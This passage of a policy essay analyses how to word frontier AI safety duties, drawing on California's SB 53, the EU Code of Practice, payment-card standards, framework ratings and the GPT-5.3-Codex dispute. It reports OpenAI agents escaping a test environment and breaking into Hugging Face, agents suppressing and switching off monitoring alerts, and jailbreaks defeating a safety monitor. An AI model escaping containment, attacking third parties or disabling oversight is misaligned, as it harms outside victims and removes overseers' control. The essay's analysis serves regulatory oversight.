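California tried to combine the two sets of arguments. Newsom commissioned a group of scholars in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommends a "trust but verify" approach. The state would draw on companies' expertise and require them to publish information about their systems. The companies' safety claims would then face independent checks, including outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after release. The scholars considered this necessary because companies disclosed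 little about their data, safety practices and pre-release tests.

Ziosi and others give a further reason, the "evidence dilemma", in a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence for later policies. In the terms of Schuett and colleagues, a flexible duty today generates the knowledge that drafters need to write a more specific one later.

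This only works if the evidence reaches someone who can check it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair, because California's 2025 law relies mostly on trusting companies, and the state passed a law on independent verification organisations only in 2026.

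### Seven assumptions and the evidence from 2026

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and that governments urgently build the capacity for this oversight. Citing them in support of flexible duties without oversight leaves out the last two recommendations.

The advice rests on seven assumptions:

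1. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
3. Frontier developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
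7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-based approach may be better if one or more of these assumptions is wrong. They wrote in 2024, and events have since tested some of the assumptions.

The most important incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models for cyber capability in an environment it had designed to be isolated from the internet. The AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint describes about 700 agents and an intrusion of roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California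 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets.

The governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities elsewhere. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

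These events weaken the first assumption for one kind of risk. In 2024, the danger that an agent would attack a stranger during its own safety test was largely hypothetical. Now a drafter can describe how it happens, and OpenAI has named more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring as remedies. That supports fixed requirements for containing tests. The failures of monitoring, however, support leaving the method of supervision open. OpenAI research published in November found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If the leading developers don't know how to supervise their agents reliably, a legislature can't prescribe the method, but it can state the aim and demand close oversight, as the second assumption would suggest.

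On incentives, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested this claim, and the two counts may rest on different definitions of an incident. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has been transparent about its efforts to address the problem. The attack is also hard to attribute to incentives alone, because the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which the company had every reason to protect.

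Schuett and colleagues leave open whether bad incentives favour rules or principles in general, since a developer that would abuse a vague principle might also game a precise rule. They are clearer about disclosure, arguing that a company that would rather keep information to itself needs a specific duty to hand it over. The allegation about the 80 incidents, if true, strengthens that argument considerably.

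Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, both far broader than any AI rule. These laws let him challenge conduct that no legislator had foreseen, which counts in favour of principles. However, he could use them only after the attack, he must now persuade a court, and the civil penalty he seeks is $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A specific duty to contain the test would have been easier to enforce, and an inspector could have checked compliance before July.

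The sixth assumption, that regulators are better at judging than at drafting, has some support in California's plans. Under the proposals of November 2026, the state would set baseline standards and licensed verification organisations would turn them into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, so officials would judge results without writing the tests. The proposal depends heavily on access, because regulators can judge only what they can see.

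Regulators are slowly gaining expertise, but California is hiring from the same small group of people as the AI companies. One writer of the Carnegie report has since moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI.

The assumption about legal uncertainty holds for a few rich companies. It will hold less well if hundreds of models cross the EU's compute threshold, as the EU Code's lead drafters have warned. Smaller developers would have more use for a plain list of what to do. The events of 2026 barely affect the third assumption, because developers still have the best access to their own models.

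All of this advice assumes there is time to begin with principles and tighten them later. Rob Wiblin disputes that in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, could become possible by the summer of 2027. Limits would then have to be in place within nine months at most. California's proposals, which were still only recommendations in early December 2026, would let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to such work. Such a cap is a fixed requirement for a poorly understood risk, which the method normally discourages. The argument for it is that the state can measure computing power now and might not get another chance to set limits. The strength of this argument depends mostly on how much weight one gives Wiblin's forecast, which is far from settled.

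### The cyber test, weight security and incident reports

The table shows the results of applying the method to three of Tarnbrook's duties, after allowing for the evidence from 2026.

| Duty | What drafters know | Tarnbrook's interest | How specific to be | Who should write the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous cyber capability | The danger is fairly clear, but the best test keeps changing | A quick result that allows release | Fix the timing and the containment, leave the choice of tests open | Tarnbrook for the tests, under close review; a regulator for the containment |
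| Protect the model weights | Ordinary security is familiar, but some attacks on AI systems are not | To protect its property, though others would bear much of the harm from a theft | Fix a baseline and state an aim above it | A regulator or standards body, with national security experts |
| Report incidents | The state knows roughly what it needs to be told | Often to say little | Fix the recipient, deadline and contents | A regulator |

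Schuett and colleagues would keep the testing duty abstract, even in voluntary standards. The difficulty is elicitation, which means using tools, better prompts or further training to draw out everything a model can do. A model that fails a task with a plain prompt may solve it with the right tools. The best approach differs from model to model, so Tarnbrook's engineers are better placed to choose it than an official. A rule that prescribes 40 tasks and ten attempts is too specific. A law could still specify which types of capability to test for, and require developers to involve independent testers and take the results into account when deciding whether to release a model.

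The attack on Hugging Face shows that this duty also requires the developer to contain the test, because a cyber test gives an agent tools and a reason to attack something. A drafter can be more specific about containment, and it would be better to fix the result and how to check it than to require only that the test run in an isolated environment. Tarnbrook could comply with that requirement just by building such an environment, but OpenAI had built one and the attack still happened. The law could instead say, for example, that no connection may leave the environment, that someone outside the test team must try to break out before the test begins, and that the run must stop at the first unauthorised connection. Tarnbrook would remain free to choose the attack tasks and how to engineer the isolation.

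Weight security falls between the requirements to fix and those to leave open. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, at a fraction of the cost of training it. Good protection depends heavily on how each company has built its systems, and specialists don't yet know which attacks unique to AI are practical. But governments have long experience of defending secrets against foreign states, and experts have already written fairly prescriptive guidance for AI companies. Drafters of capability tests have much less experience to draw on.

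The duty also has to specify which attacker the developer must withstand. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from US companies, and suggests that Congress could make companies fix this before they train more powerful models. He doesn't present proof of a theft, but the possibility matters for the wording because controls that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service. Tarnbrook could therefore owe a fixed baseline, such as strict limits on who can copy the weights, together with a broader duty to withstand a named class of attacker. The broader duty should also stay open because conventional security guidance wasn't written for some attackers, such as the company's own agents that intruded into OpenAI's research infrastructure.

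Incident reporting can be the most specific of the three, because a drafter only needs to know what the state wants to learn, not which test would reveal the danger. Regulators routinely collect information, and Schuett and colleagues would have them write the details themselves because industry has more influence over standards bodies than over regulators. Bommasani and colleagues add that no safety policy prevents every serious harm, so the state needs to find out what went wrong after release. It may then learn whether any existing agency has the power to act.

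California's advisers recommend going further by cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A company may know little after two days, so a sensible rule would have Tarnbrook send a short notice first and a full account later.

Defining an incident is the harder problem. A deadline has no effect on an event that falls outside the definition, and the three state laws can miss an intrusion in which nobody was hurt. Any fixed definition will have gaps like this, so somebody must be able to amend it quickly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general make rules about definitions. Under the final law, the Department of Technology instead sends recommendations to the Legislature,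 which is usually the slowest of the available bodies to change a text.

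## Writing a flexible requirement that can be failed

It would be very hard to prove that Tarnbrook had broken the flexible version of its cyber duty, because Tarnbrook and the inspector could disagree about whether a test is "appropriate". The requirement can let the developer choose the tests, but it must define some outcomes as failure in terms an outsider can recognise.

### Six things to settle in the wording

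A drafter can leave the method open and still settle the following:

- The aim. "Find out whether the model could carry out a damaging attack without expert help" is narrow enough to rule out some methods. "Assess cyber risk" isn't.
- A measurable condition, such as a score, a count or an event, that decides whether the developer has to do something further.
- The evidence the developer owes, whether or not anybody asks for it.
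- A named decision-maker, so that a particular person has to sign and answer for the result.
- A deadline, preferably tied to an event that outsiders can see, such as a release.
- The burden of proof. If a developer departs from the standard method, or if its results are inconclusive, the wording should say who has to prove what.

A case in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which describes work by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, shows how much the measurable condition matters. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Because the score was clearly over the limit, xAI could only dispute the rule's scope, and it said that the threshold did not apply to a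 model designed for coding.

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had also run additional ones. Most people would call the jump in score material, but without a number in the framework, an outsider can't prove that the update required new evaluations.

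A numerical requirement has its own problems. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on MASK, but no one can tell from the score alone whether xAI made the model more honest or just trained it to pass. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing a threshold could have forced a slowdown while competitors carried on. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, a developer that can fail a requirement has a motive not to discover that it has failed, so the requirement should specify what evidence is needed and who bears the burden of proof, as well as the threshold.

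### Alternative means in the EU's Code

The burden of proof matters most when a developer replaces a standard method with its own. Several provisions in the EU's Code of Practice allow this, but only some of them work as equivalence clauses.

One of the Code's recitals says that when providers can demonstrate equal or better safety through more efficient means, their innovations deserve recognition and consideration for wider use. The recital encourages such innovations but doesn't release any provider from a commitment.

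Many of the safety measures only require something "appropriate". The EU AI Office defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A signatory that relies on a particular best practice or a newer method must keep a written justification and produce it if the AI Office asks. But there is usually no default method to depart from, and if the AI Office never asks, the justification may go unread outside the company.

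The security commitment contains a true equivalence clause. If Tarnbrook signed the Code and wanted to use it, it would go through these steps:

1. It writes a security goal that names the attackers it has to withstand. These must include insiders, which under the Code can be AI models as well as people, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.
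2. It finds the listed measure and the objective behind it. One measure is to encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a type of security chip. The objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights in storage and transport.
3. It puts an alternative in place, such as keeping the keys in a separate hardware vault. The alternative has to achieve the same objective.
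4. It explains in its model report how the alternative does so.
5. It gives the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market.

This covers most of what a drafter needs. The aim is specific, the default is written down, and whoever departs from it must justify the change in a document with a due date. But Tarnbrook can make the change without prior approval, and the clause doesn't prescribe a test of the substitute. The Code's general security duties, such as having testers try to break in, would apply to the substitute only "as appropriate".

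If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can also send an interim report first and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to justify replacing a security measure. Tarnbrook could therefore release a model with an unusual way of storing its keys and justify that method three weeks later.

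For company governance, the Code instead presumes that a signatory has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, a board committee or independent body oversees systemic risk and the executive who monitors that risk doesn't also run research or product development. A signatory with another structure can still comply, but it loses the presumption. A presumption is useful when a drafter knows one good arrangement and doesn't want to forbid others.

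### When a signatory can skip outside evaluation

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test a model, in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions. An exception is weaker than an equivalence clause because it doesn't require the company to achieve the same result another way.

Tarnbrook could use one exception if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Tarnbrook must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's benchmark scores for general ability and for the risk in question must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Tarnbrook must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The test is fairly checkable because it relies partly on scores, and Tarnbrook has to justify the comparison in its model report.

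The rule for choosing a reference model is looser. Tarnbrook can use a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, as long as Tarnbrook knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the model later loses its status as a reference, Tarnbrook has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

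Tarnbrook could use the other exception if it can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give that uncertainty. A company that offered evaluators poor terms might find nobody, add a sentence about uncertainty to its report and go ahead. The AI Office could object that the Code entitles evaluators to adequate access, time and resources, but it would need to see what the company had offered. A drafter could close most of this gap by requiring the company to file the call and the replies, and by setting a stricter release threshold for any model without external testing.

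### The customized approach for payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has a stricter equivalence clause, called the "customized approach". The PCI Security Standards Council, which the large card brands founded, added it in version 4.0 in 2022. The standard applies to businesses that handle card payments, mainly through their contracts with banks and card companies.

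Under the usual "defined approach", a firm does what the requirement says and an assessor follows the test procedure printed beside it. Most requirements also state an objective. For example, passwords generally need at least 12 characters, with both letters and numbers, and the objective is that an attacker can't guess a password by brute force. Under the "customized approach", a firm can meet that objective with a different control.

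In exchange, the firm must produce two documents for each such control. The controls matrix describes what the control is, where it operates, who is responsible for it, how it meets the objective and how the firm knows it keeps working. The targeted risk analysis starts from the harm the original requirement was meant to prevent and explains how the new control changes the likelihood and impact of that harm. Senior management must approve the analysis, and the firm must repeat it at least every 12 months. The firm must also test the control itself and keep the results.

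The assessor then reviews all of this and writes new test procedures, since the printed ones no longer fit. They then carry out the tests and record the results in a formal report. Merchants can't devise their own alternatives to some requirements, such as the ban on storing a card's security code after a payment has been authorised.

Firms that use the standard's self-assessment questionnaire can't use the customized approach. To use it, they need a full assessment by either an outside qualified security assessor or an internal security assessor, who is an employee trained by the Council. The rule therefore excludes the lightest form of checking without always requiring a third party.

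| | EU Code: replacing a listed security measure | EU Code: skipping outside evaluation | PCI DSS: customized approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The substitute achieves the stated objective | The model is similar to a reference model, or no qualified evaluator was available | The substitute achieves the stated objective |
| Evidence | Justification in the model report | Justification in the model report | Controls matrix, yearly risk analysis, test results |
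| Who tests the substitute | No specific test in the clause | There is no substitute | The company, then an assessor |
| Closed to anyone? | No | No | Yes, firms that use the self-assessment questionnaire |

The card standard makes the flexible option more work than the default, which discourages firms from using it as a loophole. Drafters of AI frameworks could copy the documents and the restriction on self-assessment fairly easily, but the assessor's job would be harder to copy. An assessor can attack a password system and see whether it holds, but nobody knows a model's true cyber capability, so there is nothing certain to compare a new test with. The best substitute is probably to run the old and new tests on the same models and see whether the new one misses anything the old one catches.

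### How company frameworks are worded

Company frameworks are mostly much looser than either of these texts. The most detailed evidence is a study that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025, and later revised, for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. The twelve frameworks in the study scored from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company could reach 54% by adopting every peer's best practice.

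The 65 criteria fall into four groups, which count equally. A framework's score on each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100%, with 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one. One researcher scored three of the groups and a second scored the fourth, and two others then reviewed everything for consistency. A firm promise ("we will") earned more than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). The study includes the reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

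| Group of criteria | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |

The gap between the median and the combined best practices is largest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist in banking, aviation and nuclear power but most AI companies haven't adopted them, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, a drafter can require a named decision-maker today but will find it harder to require a measurable level of acceptable risk.

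Deadlines also look feasible. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it tests, in both time and computing power, and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on this criterion.

The study's findings on "may" and "as appropriate" are clearest where a company changed its wording. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain situations, but in the August version it wrote that it "may" notify them. xAI also promised in the draft that external red teams would test safeguards, but later said only that it may give such teams unredacted documents. Google DeepMind used to say that it would update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming and revised threat models, but now says that it may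 do so "if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and stopped giving a twofold speed-up as its example of AI substantially accelerating AI research.

Each of these edits removes something that made the requirement checkable, such as the duty itself, the decision-maker or the number. There may be good reasons for some of them, and a company's practice may not have changed. But an outsider who could have caught a breach of the old text can't catch one under the new text. The word "appropriate" is less of a problem where the drafter defines it and demands a justification, as the EU's Code does, but the company frameworks usually commit to nothing more specific.

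The study has limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues state themselves. They scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. They also checked whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, so a company can earn marks for a threshold that is far too high. Other raters give different scores. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives them 20% and 21%. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is still a reason to discount that ranking somewhat.

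The highest score in the study, Anthropic's 34%, is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a May 2025 document that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. In December 2025 Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues left out because the older policy was more comprehensive. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote the separate framework to satisfy California's SB 53, and it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. If Gallagher is right, the policy that received the score was never the one that bound Anthropic under California law.

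### Risk measured against competitors

Several companies make their safeguards depend on what other companies do. Google DeepMind's current framework allows it to justify a release partly by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. In the version that SaferAI scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, though it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

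Such clauses are defensible because, if a dangerous model is already available, holding back a similar one may greatly disadvantage the cautious company and protect almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a version of this argument against static thresholds.

If a rule limits how much risk a new model may add to the risk from models already on the market, the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose Tarnbrook and its rival both follow such a rule, and the rival's model solves 50% of a set of attack tasks. Tarnbrook releases a model that solves 55%, the rival releases one that solves 60%, and after four more releases the figure is 80%. Neither company has broken the rule, because each release added only five points, but both might have refused to go from 50% to 80% in one step. Outsiders also can't check compliance without knowing what competitors' models can do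 and how well their safeguards work.

A drafter who wants to allow comparisons with other models without letting the baseline drift could fix it at a named date and set an absolute limit that no comparison can override. The company should also have to tell the regulator when it relies on such a comparison. The security exemption in the EU's Code makes some sense because it compares a model only with those that anyone can download, so a thief would gain little by stealing it. A competitor's model that people can use only through a monitored service is a much weaker justification.

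### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about a month after SB 53 began to require large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and OpenAI may not release a model rated High until it has safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) reported.

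GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, it was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations. OpenAI considered those results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It still gave the model that rating as a precaution because it could not rule out High capability.

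The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had then failed to apply all the safeguards the rating requires. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the disputed safeguards as those against misalignment, which protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI had put most of its effort into preventing misuse by customers.

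OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it.

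Critics disputed that the documents were ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that they didn't look ambiguous to him, and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

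The system card helps the critics more than it helps OpenAI. In it, OpenAI describes monitoring the model's use inside the company, but concedes that this happens after the fact and would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. OpenAI's defence therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement not applying. On OpenAI's reading, this binding requirement was triggered by long-range autonomy, which nobody could yet measure properly. OpenAI admits that it has no robust evaluations or thresholds for this capability. When it updated the framework in April 2025, it listed long-range autonomy among its "Research Categories", areas for which it was still developing threat models and advanced evaluations.

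OpenAI also used opposite burdens of proof in the same document. It assumed the model's cyber capability was dangerous because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed its autonomy was safe because it had no evidence otherwise. If it had applied the more cautious rule to both, it would have had to implement the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework, unless it could show that the model lacked the relevant autonomy.

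The requirement that safeguards against misuse "sufficiently minimize" the risk has a related weakness. Red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a safeguard across many requests, and found six complete ones in the monitor that blocks dangerous answers. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI said it would fix the red teams' jailbreaks but judged that they need not delay the release, given their nature and its other layers of protection. That decision may have been reasonable, but nobody could have shown it was wrong, because the framework doesn't say how many jailbreaks would have been too many.

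California did not say in February whether it agreed with either side. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't comment on investigations, including whether one existed. The state did sue OpenAI in November, but over the attack on Hugging Face and under older, broader laws.

The same kind of argument came up again after that attack. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that the model involved, which OpenAI had been using internally, appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical cyber capability. Under the framework, development of a model with that capability must wait for stronger safeguards. He asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation. An outsider could compare the definition with what the agents had done, but could not make the designation.

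### Tarnbrook's duty, rewritten

The version below leaves the choice of tests open. Its threshold comes from METR's template, the idea of a burdensome alternative from the card standard, and several precautions from the OpenAI dispute. The details are illustrative, and a regulator would have to adjust the numbers.

> (1) Before releasing a model, the developer shall determine whether the model could carry out a damaging cyberattack without expert help if an attacker gave it suitable tools and further training. (2) The developer shall treat the model as dangerous if it solves at least half of a set of attack tasks that each take a median human expert eight hours. (3) The standard test is the task set that the regulator names each year. The developer may use another test if it has run both on at least two earlier models and the other test showed at least as much capability each time. It shall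 publish this comparison. (4) At least 14 days before release, the developer shall publish the test used, the number of tasks and attempts, the score, the tools and training given to the model, and the name of the executive who approved the result. That executive shall not be responsible for the product. The developer shall give the regulator the full logs on the same day. (5) The developer shall not release a dangerous model until it has published evidence that each safeguard listed for such models in its framework has passed the test stated there. (6) If a result is missing or inconclusive, the developer shall treat the model as dangerous. Neither another capability nor a competitor's release changes this duty. If the wording is ambiguous, the stricter reading applies.

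Tarnbrook can still build its own tests, choose its own tools and decide how to bring out the model's abilities, but an outsider can now find a breach without access to the company. If Tarnbrook publishes its results on 20 February and releases the model on 1 March, it has published too late. If it reports 22 solved tasks out of 40 and releases the model without evidence about its safeguards, it has broken the fifth point. If it used its own test and published no comparison, the result doesn't count, and the model is treated as dangerous by default. A separate fixed duty should cover containing the test.

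The sixth point would have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it would also delay harmless models whose tests were botched. Tarnbrook would fairly complain about such a delay. It could end the delay by running the standard test, which is much easier than proving after a release that an untested model was dangerous.

Outsiders would still be unable to see some failures. Tarnbrook could give the model poor tools and honestly report the low score that resulted. If a university later got the released model to complete 30 of the 40 tasks, where Tarnbrook had reported 12, that would be good reason to suspect the original test, but the university might have used a technique that didn't exist when Tarnbrook ran its test. Tarnbrook could also publish a score that its logs don't support, and only someone allowed to read the logs would find out.

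## Setting compliance levels and scoring partial compliance

If Tarnbrook reports a low score on its cyber test, a reader needs to know which tools the model had, how many times it attempted the tasks and how Tarnbrook graded the attempts. One developer might cover all this in three pages and another in one line. A drafter can set compliance levels to distinguish between these reports, but then has to decide what the lowest level requires, whether strong results on some items can make up for a missing item, and how long a party can stay below full compliance.

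Two existing schemes handle these decisions very differently. One grades reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, and the other grades the cybersecurity of US defence contractors.

### How STREAM grades a model report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, also called system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Version 1 covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what the score was compared with, and what the developer concluded.

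Some of the criteria apply only to certain tests. Three apply only if people grade the answers and three only if an AI model does, and neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Another three apply if people took the test for comparison, and two apply if nobody did. So 22 criteria apply to a test with an AI grader and no human comparison.

Each criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. A report earns nothing if it misses any of the minimum, half a point if it contains all of the minimum, and one point if it also contains all or most of the full-credit part. The minimum alone can earn the full point when the extra details don't apply, for instance when the developer ran every question in the test.

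The criterion on statistical uncertainty is one of the shortest. STREAM doesn't cover cyber tests yet, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend. Suppose Tarnbrook's model solves 22 of 40 tasks:

| What Tarnbrook writes | Points |
|---|---|
| "The model solved 55% of the tasks." | 0 |
| "The model solved 55% of the tasks (95% confidence interval: 40% to 70%)." | 0.5 |
| "The model solved 55% of the tasks (95% confidence interval: 40% to 70%), averaged over ten runs of the full set." | 1 |

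The interval is a range of plausible values for the model's true success rate. It extends above and below the 50% threshold in Tarnbrook's cyber duty.

### Superficial compliance, and what a full score means

A checklist can encourage box-ticking, and McCaslin and colleagues made preventing this one of their goals before they drafted the criteria. They removed items that wouldn't clearly give readers useful information, and replaced vague questions with specific ones. A developer could answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with one empty sentence, but would find that harder if asked what experience the question-writers had, or whether somebody independently reviewed the answer key.

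The information also has to be in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for details that a reader would have to look up in another paper. Developers can withhold details that might help an attacker, but they keep the credit only if they show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then vouches for the details in the report. Before finishing the standard, McCaslin and colleagues had five people use it to score two recent reports, then clarified its wording in response.

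The standard still has weak points. Some criteria include details that a developer must give only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders often won't notice when an applicable detail is missing. A developer can also earn full credit by disclosing poor practice. If it never checked its AI grader against human experts or another grader, it still gets the whole point if it briefly explains why. Under another criterion, the developer reports how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and "about three hours" would earn full credit.

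STREAM allows this because it grades the reporting, not the tests or the model. A report on badly flawed tests can get a perfect score as long as readers can see the flaws, and so can a report that concludes the model is extremely dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

### The scores of three model reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM in October 2025 to three reports from that spring. All three predate the standard, so the companies weren't trying to meet it.

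| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partially |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported test | 5 of 19 |

These counts include criteria that earned half a point as well as those that earned a full point, so they aren't scores. Only eight criteria earned full credit in any of the three reports. The ProtocolQA test could therefore have scored anywhere from 5.5 out of 20 (28%), if it met all eleven criteria at the minimum, to 9.5 (48%), if it earned full credit on eight of them. Reed and colleagues show the grades separately in a colour-coded chart, but quoting "11 of 20" from the text would make the report look better than it was.

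Reed and colleagues also recorded the best grade any test achieved on each criterion. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report reached the minimum, but no report did for the other seven. No report, for example, gave a sample question, fully explained how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely which results would have changed the conclusion.

Missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format and couldn't have known SecureBio's later advice, but a reader of its report would have seen no progress between the two models.

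All three graders had also helped write STREAM. As precautions, two analysts graded most of the tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and the companies could object before publication. The graders concede that reasonable observers could disagree with some of the grades. They also have the impression that model reports have become more detailed over time, so these results can't be relied on to describe current practice.

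### Why an average cannot guarantee a minimum

McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the grades in a chart and don't set a pass mark. They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every criterion. Readers will probably calculate percentages anyway, because they are easy to compare and advertise.

For example, two reports on tests might each have 22 applicable criteria. Report A meets the minimum on all of them, while Report B gets full credit on 11 and omits the other 11.

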